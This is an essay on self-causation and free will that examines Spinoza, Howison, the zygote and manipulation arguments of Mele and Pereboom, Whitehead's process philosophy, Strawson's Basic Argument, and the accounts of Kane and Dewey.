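If a man shouts at a colleague who has insulted him, a full explanation will include the insult, his bad night's sleep and perhaps how his father used to speak to him. His own nature is a small part of that explanation. He might instead understand why the remark stung, and see that his colleague had causes for making it, just as he has causes for being angry. He might also know how useful people are to one another, which Spinoza thought was one of the main things that reason teaches. If these thoughts produce a desire stronger than his anger, he will answer calmly. His understanding then explains more of what he does, so he is more active than if he had shouted, though both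 responses would be equally necessary.

He was striving to preserve himself both when he shouted and when he answered calmly, but in the second case he had a better idea of how to do it. He did not select a new last end. This account gives up the idea that self-determination requires a self-chosen aim. It therefore escapes the priority objection, because the man does not need to exist before himself or choose his aims before he has any.

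It also leaves much to luck. Spinoza says an emotion gives way only to a stronger one, and the strength of a passion depends on how the power of its outside cause compares with ours. If the insult had been worse, or the man had slept even less, the same understanding might not have been enough.

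## Whether an agent made by another can have aims of its own

Spinoza allowed that people can act from their own nature to some degree, even though other things bring them into existence. Howison's view rules this out, because he thought that an agent produced by something else has only the nature its maker gave it, and that its aims therefore belong to the maker. Aquinas had argued that God can move a will without making it less free, because God gave the will its nature. On Howison's view, God's giving the will its nature would make it unfree.

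### The clock that runs for ever

In *Harmony of Determinism and Freedom*, which tries to reconcile human freedom with an unchanging God, Howison considers a compromise in which God creates people but graciously gives them an inner nature, and they then work out their own salvation. He compares such a person to a clock made so skilfully that it runs for ever after one winding. The clock is free in relation to its wheels, because the plan built into it controls them. But the plan came from the maker's mind and the clock can only carry it out, so the intention and any credit or blame belong to the maker alone.

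The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever produces an agent by efficient causation also gives it the nature from which it acts.
2. An agent that acts from a nature someone else gave it carries out that person's plan, even if it never needs help again.
3. When one thing carries out another's plan, the aim belongs to the planner, who alone deserves the credit or blame.
4. A free agent acts on its own aims and answers for what it does.
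5. Therefore, nothing that another produces by efficient causation is free.

Howison's clock runs forever without help from its maker, yet it seems no freer than one that needs winding every week. He makes it run forever because someone might think a creature becomes independent once its maker stops helping it.

The third premise is doubtful. A clock has no intentions, so the only intention there could be is its maker's, but people can have intentions of their own. Suppose two doctors have a daughter because they want another doctor in the family, and she becomes one because she wants to treat the sick. Both she and her parents intended this, and the credit her parents deserve does not reduce hers. The second premise assumes that a creature's nature settles everything it does. If God gave people a nature that left some choices open, they would not simply be carrying out a plan.

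Howison's conclusion that no being that arises from efficient causation can possibly be free also applies to agents unlike the clock. Parents and evolution produce agents by efficient causation, but most parents do not plan what their children will do, and evolution involves no planning. To cover these cases, Howison needs the broader claim that an agent is unfree if its nature came from anything outside it. The clock gives this claim little support, because much of what seems to make the clock unfree is that it carries out somebody's plan.

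Howison accepted the broad conclusion that nothing produced is free. He was also sure that people are free, since otherwise it would be unjust to hold them responsible, so he inferred that nothing produced them. He concluded that human minds had no beginning and exist in eternity with God, who moves them only as a final cause, through the ideal they see in him. Howison also rejected the idea that human minds are parts of one eternal mind, because he thought a whole that determines its parts is also an efficient cause.

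### Ernie and the goddess

Later philosophers have used similar stories to argue about determinism. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people in such a universe could still be free and responsible for what they do, and incompatibilists deny it.

In *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), Fischer quotes a story from Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe, she works out which zygote would grow into someone who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who is mentally healthy, well informed and extremely self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that a certain action would be best, and does it, bringing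 about the event as Diana intended.

Mele builds the zygote argument on this story:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between this and the way any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

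Mele does not endorse this conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step.

Ernie is a better test case than the clock because he has intentions and good judgement of his own. If he still seems unfree, the reason cannot be that only Diana has a mind. The zygote argument has a narrower conclusion than Howison's, because it is only about determinism. Howison's conclusion also covers people whose choices the laws of nature leave open, if anything produced them.

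Mickelson proposes a version of the argument closer to Howison's, in which Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, rather than because of deterministic laws. If that is right, only agents who created themselves in that way can be free, whether or not determinism is true. Being *causa sui* is then a condition of freedom, as it is in Galen Strawson's argument about choosing one's own character.

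### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The philosopher Derk Pereboom connects design with ordinary life through a series of four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. The summary below draws on McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014), except for the first case, which is from a later version that De Marco and Cyr quote in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024).

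1. Neuroscientists can change Plum's brain states whenever they like. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason in an often egoistic way, but they cannot control him directly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason like this when he was too young to prevent it.
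4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and he reasons just as egoistically.

Pereboom stipulates that in every case Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for free action. Plum acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. He identifies with the desire he acts on, responds to reasons in a sane and stable way, and can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

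Most people would say that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation for this is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. Like Spinoza with his stone, Pereboom wants to show that people feel free only because they cannot see the causes of their decisions. He means the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good.

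The last case has no maker and no plan, so the series provides what Howison's argument lacked, a way to get from an agent that carries out a plan to one that has merely natural causes. But something other than determinism may make Plum seem unfree at the start of the series. De Marco and Cyr discuss variations in which the manipulated person has a small chance of falling unconscious just before deciding. Nothing then determines Plum's decision, yet he still does not seem responsible. This suggests that the neuroscientists' control troubles people, and that control is missing from the ordinary case.

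### Accepting that a designed agent can be free

Howison and these later philosophers are dealing with four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent that someone designed is not free.
- Nothing that matters to freedom separates a designed agent from one that natural causes produced.
- Natural causes produce human beings, including their minds.
- Some human beings are free.

Howison rejects the claim that natural causes produce human minds, which anyone who thinks biology can explain where minds come from will find hard to accept. Pereboom's argument implies that nobody is free if determinism is true. Other philosophers avoid both conclusions by denying that design takes away freedom, or by looking for a difference between designed agents and ordinary humans.

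Fischer denies that being designed affects an agent's responsibility. He imagines that Ernie's parents are an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who did not want a child and whose contraception failed. Their not wanting him has no bearing on whether he is responsible for something he does at thirty. Fischer then changes the story in stages. The couple want a baby, then they want a baby of a particular kind, and finally they conceive him at a certain moment because they believe that doing so will lead him to perform that action. Fischer does not think any of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility, and he sees no reason why replacing the couple with a goddess would.

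Fischer admits that this reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who first judges Ernie unfree in Diana's case can apply the same judgement to John and Mary's child. Fischer calls this a stalemate and says that his example gives no positive support to compatibilism. The example does weaken the case for thinking that Diana's *intention* makes Ernie unfree. But Howison could accept this point about intention and say that John and Mary would also make Ernie unfree if they really produced his mind.

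McKenna also starts from the ordinary case, but he applies the method to Plum. He asks us to imagine an ordinary Plum who had a normal moral education and can feel remorse, resentment and gratitude. An open-minded person should not assume either that this Plum is free or that he isn't. If Pereboom is right that the cases do not differ in any way that matters, we should be equally undecided about the Plum whose reasoning the neuroscientists control. McKenna claims only that it is not clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility. He goes further about Ernie, and thinks compatibilists can safely say that Ernie is free and responsible.

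Pereboom replied that if we are undecided about the ordinary case, we should be open to learning from clearer ones, such as that of the neuroscientists. McKenna accepts that their case should make a neutral person somewhat less confident that Plum could be responsible. But he thinks that other cases count in the opposite direction. He describes Ann, whose childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death during the early days of chemotherapy. The experience taught her that life should not be wasted. She did not choose to learn this, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would consider her responsible for how she lives. Pereboom's view implies that she is not, and he admits that this counts against it. McKenna also argues that because we learned to use ideas such as responsibility in ordinary life, our judgements are less reliable about cases far removed from it. This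 would apply to Howison's clock too, since nobody has experience of judging the creatures of a perfect clockmaker.

McKenna acknowledges that his position also has a drawback. It implies that Ernie could deserve blame for a murder even if Diana had designed him to commit it and had arranged everything before he was born.

Howison worried in particular about justice between God and the people he made. De Marco and Cyr describe a similar case from Patrick Todd, in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones for selfish reasons. It seems wrong for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. Matt King replies that if Ernie were not blameworthy, it would be equally wrong for Jones's family to blame him, yet it seems *especially* wrong for God to do so. King's point suggests that makers might lose the right to blame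 their creations even if those creations are no less responsible. If so, Howison was right that such a God could not fairly condemn his creatures, but wrong to conclude that they are not free.

### Whether it matters how a person got their aims

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Harry Frankfurt, who held that it makes no difference how a person came to have a desire, as long as they are doing what they want, they are "wholeheartedly behind" the desire, and it fits well with the rest of their mind. On this view, Ernie's aims can be as much his own as anyone's.

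Frankfurt's view has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In one of Mele's stories, Sally is among the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, a man who freely made himself into an enthusiastic killer. Sally wakes up with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. If Frankfurt is right, Sally is as responsible for killing her neighbour as Chuck is for his own killings.

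Robert Kane raised a related objection, which McKenna quotes. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people can do whatever they want, because their community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted and content. Kane nevertheless denied, as Howison would have, that their wills are their own, because their conditioners created their ends for them.

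Mele thinks a person's history matters, but not because people have to create their own ends. He argues that Sally is not responsible for the killing because others, suddenly and without her consent, erased values she was responsible for having and gave her new ones that made the killing attractive. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco describes a wider family of views on which what matters is whether someone acquired their attitudes in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life.

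These views explain what went wrong with Sally, but they do not help Howison. Diana finished her work before Ernie existed as a person, so, as De Marco and Cyr point out, his history does not bypass his developed capacities any more than anyone else's does. A creator who gives a creature its first aims does not override its aims, because it had none before.

One could instead say that Ernie is unfree because somebody controlled the outcome. This would distinguish him from people with ordinary parents, but it has trouble with another of De Marco and Cyr's examples. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, until a strange electromagnetic storm gives her the values of a killer overnight. Nobody manipulated Natalie, but if Sally is not responsible, it is hard to see why Natalie would be.

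### Originating an aim and owning it

The clock did not give itself its aim, does not benefit from it, and cannot revise it. Because all three are true of the clock, the example does not show which of them makes it unfree. In agents with minds, some of these can be true without the others.

Suppose the event Diana wants is the opening of a bridge, which will win her a bet with another god. Ernie builds the bridge because people in his town keep drowning in the river. Diana is responsible for his having this aim, and the bridge serves her purpose. But it also serves the people Ernie cares about, and he would still have good reason to want it if he found out about the bet. Now suppose she had designed him to ruin his health in her service and to be glad to do it. She gives him his aim in both cases, but she makes him live for her and not for himself only in the second. This difference mattered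 to Aristotle when he contrasted the free man with the slave.

The difference may also explain some people's reactions to the original story. De Marco and Cyr report a dilemma from Kadri Vihvelin, who supposes that people judge Ernie unfree because they see him as Diana's tool. If that is a good reason, Ernie differs in a relevant way from ordinary people, who are nobody's tools. If it is a bad reason, the judgement is not evidence that he is unfree.

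Whether a made agent can revise its aims is a separate question. Mele stipulates that Ernie's action does not depend on any value he is unable to give up. If someone showed Ernie that a ferry would save more lives, he might abandon the bridge. Diana knows he won't, and an incompatibilist will say that he therefore could not really have changed his mind in a deterministic universe. But that objection applies equally to everyone in such a universe. Plum is worse off than Ernie while the neuroscientists have their button, because they can change how he reasons whenever he reconsiders.

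An agent that can reconsider an aim in this way can come to own it without having originated it. Mele's extreme example is Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with her beliefs, desires and values in place. She chose none of them, but she can immediately give up any of them. Mele argues that if such a being is possible, her values can be autonomously hers from the first moment. Mele also discusses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's more demanding view of ownership, which requires people to take responsibility for the mental processes that lead to their actions. To do so, they must come to see, on the basis of evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for what they do. A child can come to take this responsibility regardless of who or what gave the child its first wants.

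Howison could object that Ernie judges his aims by standards that also came from Diana. If he gives up the bridge for a ferry, it is because he wants to save lives, a wish she also gave him. Like Aquinas's sick man, he always has to start from something he already wants.

But it is not clear that Howison's uncreated minds are any better off. He says that a free mind chooses its ideal in eternity, and that this choice *is* its nature. The mind therefore never lacks a nature and has to choose one. Unlike Ernie, it did not get its ideal from anyone else, but this is only what Caterus called existing "from itself" in the negative sense. The choice then amounts to the mind fully willing what it already is. This is close to Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, and a mind with a maker could have it too.

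## Self-causation through an aim partly received: Whitehead

Howison thought that a mind could not be free if its ideal came from anyone else. Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher, took a less strict view in *Process and Reality* (1929). He held that each of the basic things in the world is *causa sui*, "cause of itself", because it aims at an ideal of itself and helps to decide what that ideal will be. But he thought it receives the first version of this aim from God.

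Whitehead thought that medieval philosophers, under Aristotle's influence, had greatly overemphasized final causes, and that modern science had reacted by overemphasizing efficient ones. He wanted to show how the two fit together.

### Moments instead of lasting things

Whitehead thought that the rocks, trees and people we usually think of as lasting, changing things each consist of much briefer events. He called such an event an actual entity, or actual occasion, and described it as an act of experience that draws many influences together into one. An occasion comes about, finishes, and from then on can only affect what follows. Whitehead says that "no thinker thinks twice" because an occasion does not last and then change.

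On this view, a human life is a long series of occasions that inherit from one another. Whitehead's example is a man's knowledge of Greek. From the time he learns the language until he forgets it, each moment of his life inherits this knowledge from earlier moments.

An act of experience need not be conscious. Whitehead uses "feeling" for any way an occasion takes something else into itself, and he thinks consciousness arises only when feelings combine in complicated ways.

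An occasion's efficient causes are the earlier occasions from which it inherits. Its final cause is its "subjective aim", the ideal of itself that guides how it combines what it has inherited. Once the occasion is fully definite, a state Whitehead calls its "satisfaction", it no longer aims at anything and becomes one of the efficient causes of later occasions.

### Answering an insult

Suppose a colleague tells a man in a meeting that his report has wasted everyone's time. Deciding how to reply would take many occasions, but we can simplify by treating the decision as a single occasion.

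The occasion begins by taking in the colleague's words, the man's tiredness, his memory that this colleague helped him last year, and the anger of the moment before. Whitehead says that a new occasion re-enacts the feelings of earlier ones, so the new moment starts out angry, without the man first observing his anger and then adopting it. All of this is efficient causation, and the occasion has no control over it.

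The occasion also takes in possibilities. The man could say something cutting, keep quiet, make a joke, or ask what is wrong with the report. Some of these suit the situation better than others.

Next, the occasion gives more weight to some feelings and less to others, which Whitehead calls valuing them up or down. The feelings also affect one another. Remembering the colleague's help may weaken the man's anger, or the anger may make last year's help look condescending. If the man is conscious of this, he knows he could give the cutting reply but need not.

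By the end, each possibility is either part of what the man is doing or excluded from it, and he has resolved to ask what is wrong with the report. The next occasion inherits this resolve as a fact about the past. It also inherits the anger, but with less force, because feelings that an occasion values down tend to fade from later occasions.

The middle stage can also be trivial, in which case the occasion only passes on what it received. Whitehead thought that little else happens in much of nature. A man who snaps back out of habit comes closer to this than one who stops to think.

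### What an occasion causes

Whitehead says that an actual entity satisfies Spinoza's notion of substance as *causa sui* because its feelings aim at the entity itself. But he claims less for it than Spinoza did for God, whose essence involves existence. The nature of the man's decision does not guarantee that it will occur, and it would not have occurred without the meeting and the insult.

Whitehead means that an occasion's own process is the reason for how it feels what it has inherited and which possibilities it takes up. Henning (2005) calls this a limited sense of *causa sui*. Every occasion settles some of the relations to its surroundings that those surroundings leave open, even if it settles very little.

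Whitehead's claim is stronger than Aquinas's in one respect. Aquinas's free person already exists and then causes his own actions, whereas Whitehead's occasion does not exist before it decides, because it partly consists of its deciding. An occasion therefore helps to cause *what* it is, though not the fact that it occurs.

Whitehead also thought that Spinoza started from a single substance and then gave no good reason for introducing particular things. In a passage that the *Contextual Index* reproduces, he calls this the gap in Spinoza's system, though he considered his own scheme closely allied to that system. Whitehead's solution was to begin with many self-causing things. He also gave them aims, which Spinoza had denied to God.

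Whitehead appeals to the experience of responsibility to show that occasions settle something. People approve of what they have done or reproach themselves for it, and he thought this was too large a part of human life to dismiss as a mistake. Spinoza would reply that his stone could reproach itself too, although a theory that treats so much of life as an illusion needs strong support.

### An aim that begins with God

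The past can give an occasion only what has already happened, but the man may never before have answered an insult with a question. Whitehead therefore needed to explain where new possibilities come from.

Whitehead drew on an exception that Hume admitted to his rule that simple ideas copy earlier impressions. Someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade by looking at the others in order. Hume thought the case too unusual to affect his rule, but Whitehead thought it showed that occasions in general can take up possibilities close to what they have inherited, though not part of it.

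He also held that every explanation must refer to something actual. Possibilities that nothing in the world has yet realised must therefore belong to some actual being, and he called this being God. God holds all possibilities together and ranks them by how well they suit each situation. A new occasion begins by feeling the part of this ranking that applies to it, which gives it its "initial aim". Whitehead thought that without God the world would have no order and nothing new.

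The initial aim is the best one for the situation, but the best available may still be bad. It also leaves alternatives open. In the case of the insult, it might favour asking about the report without ruling out the other replies. The occasion then forms its own feelings about the same possibilities God considers and may value them differently, so it could give more weight to the cutting reply. The aim becomes definite through a series of such decisions. Whitehead says responsibility is entirely concerned with these changes to the aim. The man is responsible for what he does with his anger and the cutting reply he thought of, but he is not to blame for having felt the one or thought of the other.

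The aim's first stage therefore comes from God, while its completion depends on the occasion's "self-causation". This resembles Aquinas's view that God moves people to good in general and that they determine themselves to particular goods. But Whitehead's God suggests particular possibilities, afresh at every moment. He ranks the outcomes but does not settle which one will happen, as the goddess Diana does in Mele's story.

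Howison would still object that the aim came from outside, and Whitehead's account of efficient causation supports him. An occasion receives its initial aim by feeling another actual entity, God, just as it receives its anger by feeling the moment before. Efficient causes work this way for Whitehead, so God seems to be an efficient cause of the aim in its first form. Whitehead's best answer is that the occasion can change the aim it receives, so God does not cause the aim's final form.

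However, an occasion cannot change its aim at intensity of feeling. Whitehead says that every occasion has this aim, both for itself and for the part of the future that matters to it. The aim plays the same role as the desire for happiness in Aquinas, since an occasion can settle what to pursue only within an end that it did not choose.

It is also unclear why an occasion would depart from God's ranking. If the occasion uses an inherited standard, the past seems to explain the departure. If it uses God's standard, it is hard to see why it would depart at all. Whitehead accepts that nobody can explain the final decision by tracing what came before it, so he has the same difficulty Scotus had in explaining why Ana helped her friend *instead of* going to the beach.

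Some readers of Whitehead want to keep his system but remove God from it. Sherburne, in *Whitehead without God*, lists supplying subjective aims as one of God's three main roles, so anyone who removes God has to find another source for them. Allan (2010), in *In Defense of Secularizing Whitehead*, argues that God is unnecessary and makes the system less coherent, and appeals to Whitehead's idea that even simple occasions value what they inherit. If the past supplied the initial aim, the man's aim might come largely from his own earlier life, which would make it more his own in the ordinary sense. But each earlier moment is a separate entity in this system, so the new occasion would still receive its aim from something else.

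### Who makes the decision

Whitehead says that the one who feels emerges from the feelings. If so, it is hard to see who could have made decisions while the feelings were still coming together.

Kirkpatrick's main objection in *Subjective Becoming* (1973) is that Whitehead's occasions would have to make decisions before there is a self to make them. For Whitehead, only a finished occasion is a complete, definite being, and a finished occasion can no longer decide anything, so any deciding must happen while the occasion is still forming. But Kirkpatrick argues that a decision needs a decider that already has some unity, and an unfinished occasion is still on its way to unity. He can imagine existing things producing a new one, or a new one coming together at random, but not a new one directing its own formation.

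Kirkpatrick quotes a similar complaint from Pols (1967), who wrote a book on freedom in Whitehead's philosophy. Pols says that Whitehead makes the feelings more fundamental than the subject they aim at, so the subject is only their result. Kirkpatrick concludes that calling such a subject self-causing is at best a metaphor.

This is close to the priority objection, except that it concerns deciding rather than producing. Suárez had avoided that objection by saying that an end can cause itself while it exists only in thought. But in his example, health worked through the desires of a sick man who already existed. Whitehead's occasion aims at itself, and nobody exists beforehand to have the aim.

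Whitehead could have avoided the problem by accepting a lasting self that has experiences and makes decisions. He rejected such a self partly because of an argument he adapted from Zeno. If something comes to be during one second, then something must have come to be during the first half of that second, and before that during the first quarter, and so on without end, so nothing comes first to start the process. Whitehead concluded that becoming is not continuous, and that each occasion comes about as a whole.

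The argument assumes that there must be a first thing that becomes. A car pulling away from a kerb has no first position after its starting point, since there is always a nearer one, but it still moves. A defender of lasting selves could reply that becoming likewise requires no first thing that becomes.

Some of Whitehead's followers might reply to Kirkpatrick that, since an occasion happens all at once, the subject is simply its outcome and need not exist beforehand. Ford (1974) defends Whitehead in *Kirkpatrick on Subjective Becoming*, but he thinks this reply evades the issue, because the outcome is completely definite and so cannot do any of the things a subject does. He also thinks that one stage of an occasion can come before another even though the whole occasion is a single present moment.

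His own answer is that the subject is the joint activity of the feelings. He borrows from Ivor Leclerc, who argued that when parts of a compound act on one another, their activity belongs to the whole and not to any part separately. In the case of the insult, the man's anger, his memory of being helped and the thought of asking a question change one another, with no further self behind them making the adjustments. They can do this because they share an aim. Each feeling alters the aim, and the altered aim then affects all the feelings at the next stage. The unity is unstable because it exists only while the feelings are still coming together.

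Ford recognizes that mutual influence is not enough to make a single substance, since he, Kirkpatrick and Leclerc might change one another's opinions without becoming one. He relies on the common aim to explain the difference. But the members of a committee drafting a statement also share an aim and change one another's views, and we would not normally think that a new subject had come into existence. Ford can reply that committee members exist independently, whereas feelings exist only within the occasion to which they belong, and this is a good reason to treat the feelings as one activity.

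It gives less reason to say that this activity *decides*. The feelings at the start come from the past, and the aim they share comes from God. If these fix every later adjustment, the occasion is only the place where other causes meet. Ford answers that the past does not fully explain the adjustments, and that the occasion's freedom consists in how its feelings change one another. But this still leaves Kirkpatrick's question of what makes the unexplained part a decision and not an accident. Whitehead and Ford can say that it serves the occasion's aim. That rules out changes unrelated to any purpose, but the cutting reply might also have served a version of the aim.

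Even if Ford is right, his subject lasts only as long as a single occasion. Kirkpatrick objects that we ordinarily think of one self that was awake yesterday, is asleep now, and can carry out what it intends. In Whitehead's system, the occasion that resolves to ask about the report is over before the man speaks. Later occasions inherit the resolve and can still value it up or down, so the man may yet say something cutting. Whitehead would call all these occasions one man because of what they inherit from one another, but he calls each occasion, not the man, *causa sui*.

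## Whether anyone can choose the character from which they choose: Strawson and Callard

Whitehead thought that people are responsible for what they do because each moment of their experience helps to cause itself. More than forty years earlier, in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche had called *causa sui* ("cause of itself") "the best self-contradiction that has yet been conceived". He thought that pride attracts people to the idea, because they want to bear full responsibility for their actions and leave none to God, the world, their ancestors, chance or society. To do so, he said, they would have to pull themselves into existence by their own hair, with more daring than Baron Munchausen, the fictional braggart who got out of a swamp that way.

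Nietzsche's joke about the baron pulling himself up by his own hair is a version of the priority objection, that a thing would already have to exist in order to cause its own existence. The objection works against anyone who claims to have caused their own existence. But a woman who wants full credit for nursing a sick friend isn't claiming that, and Nietzsche does not explain why she would need to. He also rejected the opposite view, that people's wills are unfree. He thought causes and effects are fictions people use to describe the world to one another, and that in real life wills are only strong or weak.

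### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, quotes Nietzsche's remark and explains why the woman might need to have created herself after all, at least in some mental respects. He calls his reasoning the Basic Argument:

1. People who act for a reason do what they do because of how they are mentally, which includes what they want and value.
2. To be ultimately responsible for an action, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for how they are, at least in the respects that led to the action.
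3. To be ultimately responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making themselves so.
4. Nobody can make a reasoned choice about how to be without already having some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. They must be ultimately responsible for those principles too, so they must have chosen them, and that choice needed still earlier principles.
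6. Ultimate responsibility would therefore require people to complete an endless series of choices, which is impossible.

Suppose a man finds a wallet and returns it because he is honest. When he was twenty, he told a lie that cost a friend her job, felt ashamed, and trained himself to tell the truth. He chose to become honest because he cared about his friend and hated feeling ashamed. Perhaps his parents taught him to care about such things, or perhaps he was born with a tender conscience. If he chose to care, he must have had a reason, and we can ask where that reason came from.

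Aquinas used a similar regress but still thought people could be responsible for what they did, whereas Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Strawson's argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. If some of the man's traits arose by chance, he did not choose those either. It also does not help to imagine a self that stands apart from the man's character, considers what his character inclines him to do, and then decides. Such a self would decide as it does because of how *it* is, and would need to be responsible for that.

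### Which responsibility the argument denies

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by ultimate responsibility. If people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some and eternal bliss a just reward for others. He says that people can understand the idea without believing the story, and that many atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility. Without it, he says, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

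The argument is compatible with other kinds of self-direction, and Strawson accepts that people can change themselves in some respects. The man with the wallet made himself more honest, and he returned it for his own reasons, without being forced. He is therefore *causa sui* in Aquinas's sense of moving himself to act. But he did not choose the concerns that first made honesty attractive to him, and the regress suggests that everyone must start with some concerns they did not choose.

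Few people find this easy to believe about themselves. Strawson imagines someone going to buy a cake with their last ten pounds and meeting a charity collector on the steps of the shop. The person feels that the choice is entirely up to them, and Strawson thinks accepting the Basic Argument would not remove the feeling. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says he can prove with complete certainty that ultimate responsibility is impossible, but cannot really accept it himself.

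Some philosophers have accepted the second step and concluded that people must have chosen how they are. Strawson's examples include Jean-Paul Sartre and Immanuel Kant, who held that a man must have made himself good or evil to be either. Howison's choice in eternity belongs in the same group. Strawson suspects that such philosophers started out certain that they were responsible and inferred from this that they had chosen how they are.

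Others reject the second step. Strawson supports it by saying that people ordinarily, if vaguely, think of themselves as answerable for how they are. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that ordinary thinking also supports the opposite view. He imagines two citizens who pass a beggar. Either would freely help if they had been lucky enough to have a good upbringing, but only one had that luck, and only that one helps. Most people would give more praise to the one who helps, even though the difference came from luck. People also believe that nobody deserves praise or blame for what they cannot control, which favours Strawson. Hartman argues that, since both beliefs are part of common sense, Strawson needs a further reason to prefer the belief about control.

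This is a good reply to a claim about responsibility, but it does not help someone who hoped to have chosen their own first aims. On Hartman's view, the helpful citizen can deserve praise for acting on a kindness that his parents gave him, even though he did not choose to be kind.

### Choices that form the self

Robert Kane, who objected to the conditioned community in *Walden Two*, agrees with Strawson that people need some responsibility for how they are, but thinks they can have it. *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (Kane, 2009) describes a young man on trial for a robbery in which he beat his victim to death. When people in the courtroom hear how he was neglected and abused as a child, they direct some of their anger at his parents, but still wonder whether he had any part in becoming the person he is. Kane thinks the answer depends on whether the young man's genes and upbringing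 settled everything or left something for him to settle.

Kane holds that people are ultimately responsible for an action only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If a cruel act follows from a cruel character, the person is ultimately responsible for it only if they helped to form that character. This threatens a regress like Strawson's. Kane stops it by supposing that some choices, which he calls self-forming actions, have no sufficient cause or motive, so being responsible for them doesn't require being responsible for something earlier. Most actions need not be self-forming. An honest woman may be unable to bring herself to steal, and still refuse of her own free will, if earlier self-forming actions helped to make her honest.

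In *Libertarianism* (2009), Kane gives the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but she is also ambitious and doesn't want to miss the meeting. Kane suggests that a conflict like this makes her brain sensitive to undetermined events in individual neurons. He pictures two networks of neurons, one carrying her moral reasons and the other her ambitious ones. Each disturbs the other, like background noise, and she chooses when one reaches a certain threshold despite the disturbance.

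The outcome might then seem to be a matter of luck. Kane replies that people can be responsible for succeeding at something even when success was not certain. A man who hits a glass table with his arm, meaning to break it, is responsible if it breaks, even if undetermined events in his nerves might have weakened the blow. The businesswoman, unlike him, wants two incompatible things, but whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts at the time.

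That shows that neither choice would be an accident in the way a slip of the hand is. It does not fully answer Strawson, who asks of an earlier version of Kane's theory why a person whose undetermined efforts improve her character is not "merely lucky". The woman's life could happen twice, exactly the same up to the moment of choice, including how hard she tried, and still turn out differently. She might help the victim the first time and over the years become more generous, but go to the meeting the second time and become harder. She would act on purpose both times, but it is difficult to see how she would control which of the two women she became.

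Kane could say that the indeterminism is there only to ensure that her past did not already settle the matter, not to give her more control. That is fair, but then her share in forming herself has to come from the two motives, and no one can have formed either motive before their first self-forming action. A small child torn between keeping a toy and sharing it did not choose to like toys or to care about other children. Kane can accept this because he requires only that people be partly responsible for how they are. Strawson would deny that this partial responsibility is ultimate.

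*Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that Kane's own view of the natural world implies that all choices are undetermined. If so, he can no longer distinguish choices that form a character from choices that a formed character determines.

### Naming the self as the cause

Some defenders of free will would say that Kane's account leaves out the woman herself, who is more than her two motives and decides between them. The American philosopher John Dewey examined this idea a century before Strawson. His paper *The Ego as Cause* (1894) replied to libertarians, who believe that people have a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. The libertarians of his day did not want to say that free choices happen without a cause, so they said that the cause is the ego, or self.

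Dewey grants, for the sake of argument, that the self causes choices, and asks what causes someone to make one choice *rather than* another. A billiard player can send a ball left or right, but if it goes left, the stroke must have differed from one that would have sent it right. Similarly, a hungry man could steal a loaf of bread but goes without. If the same self could have done either, "he himself caused it" would be just as true if he had stolen the bread, so it cannot explain why he didn't. If something about him made the difference, perhaps his pride or his fear of prison, that explains the choice, and Dewey cannot see how the libertarian still differs from a determinist.

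Scotus had the same difficulty explaining why Ana kept her promise. Dewey points out that it does not help to say the self gave more attention to one side, because we can then ask why it attended to that side.

Dewey may be asking too much of a cause. The businesswoman's concern for the victim seems to explain why she stopped, even if it did not guarantee that she would. Kane, who avoids appealing to a self outside the natural order, can therefore say what she saw in her choice as well as that she caused it. We cannot explain a choice even this far by appealing to a self considered apart from all its wants and habits, since nothing in such a self could favour the victim or the meeting.

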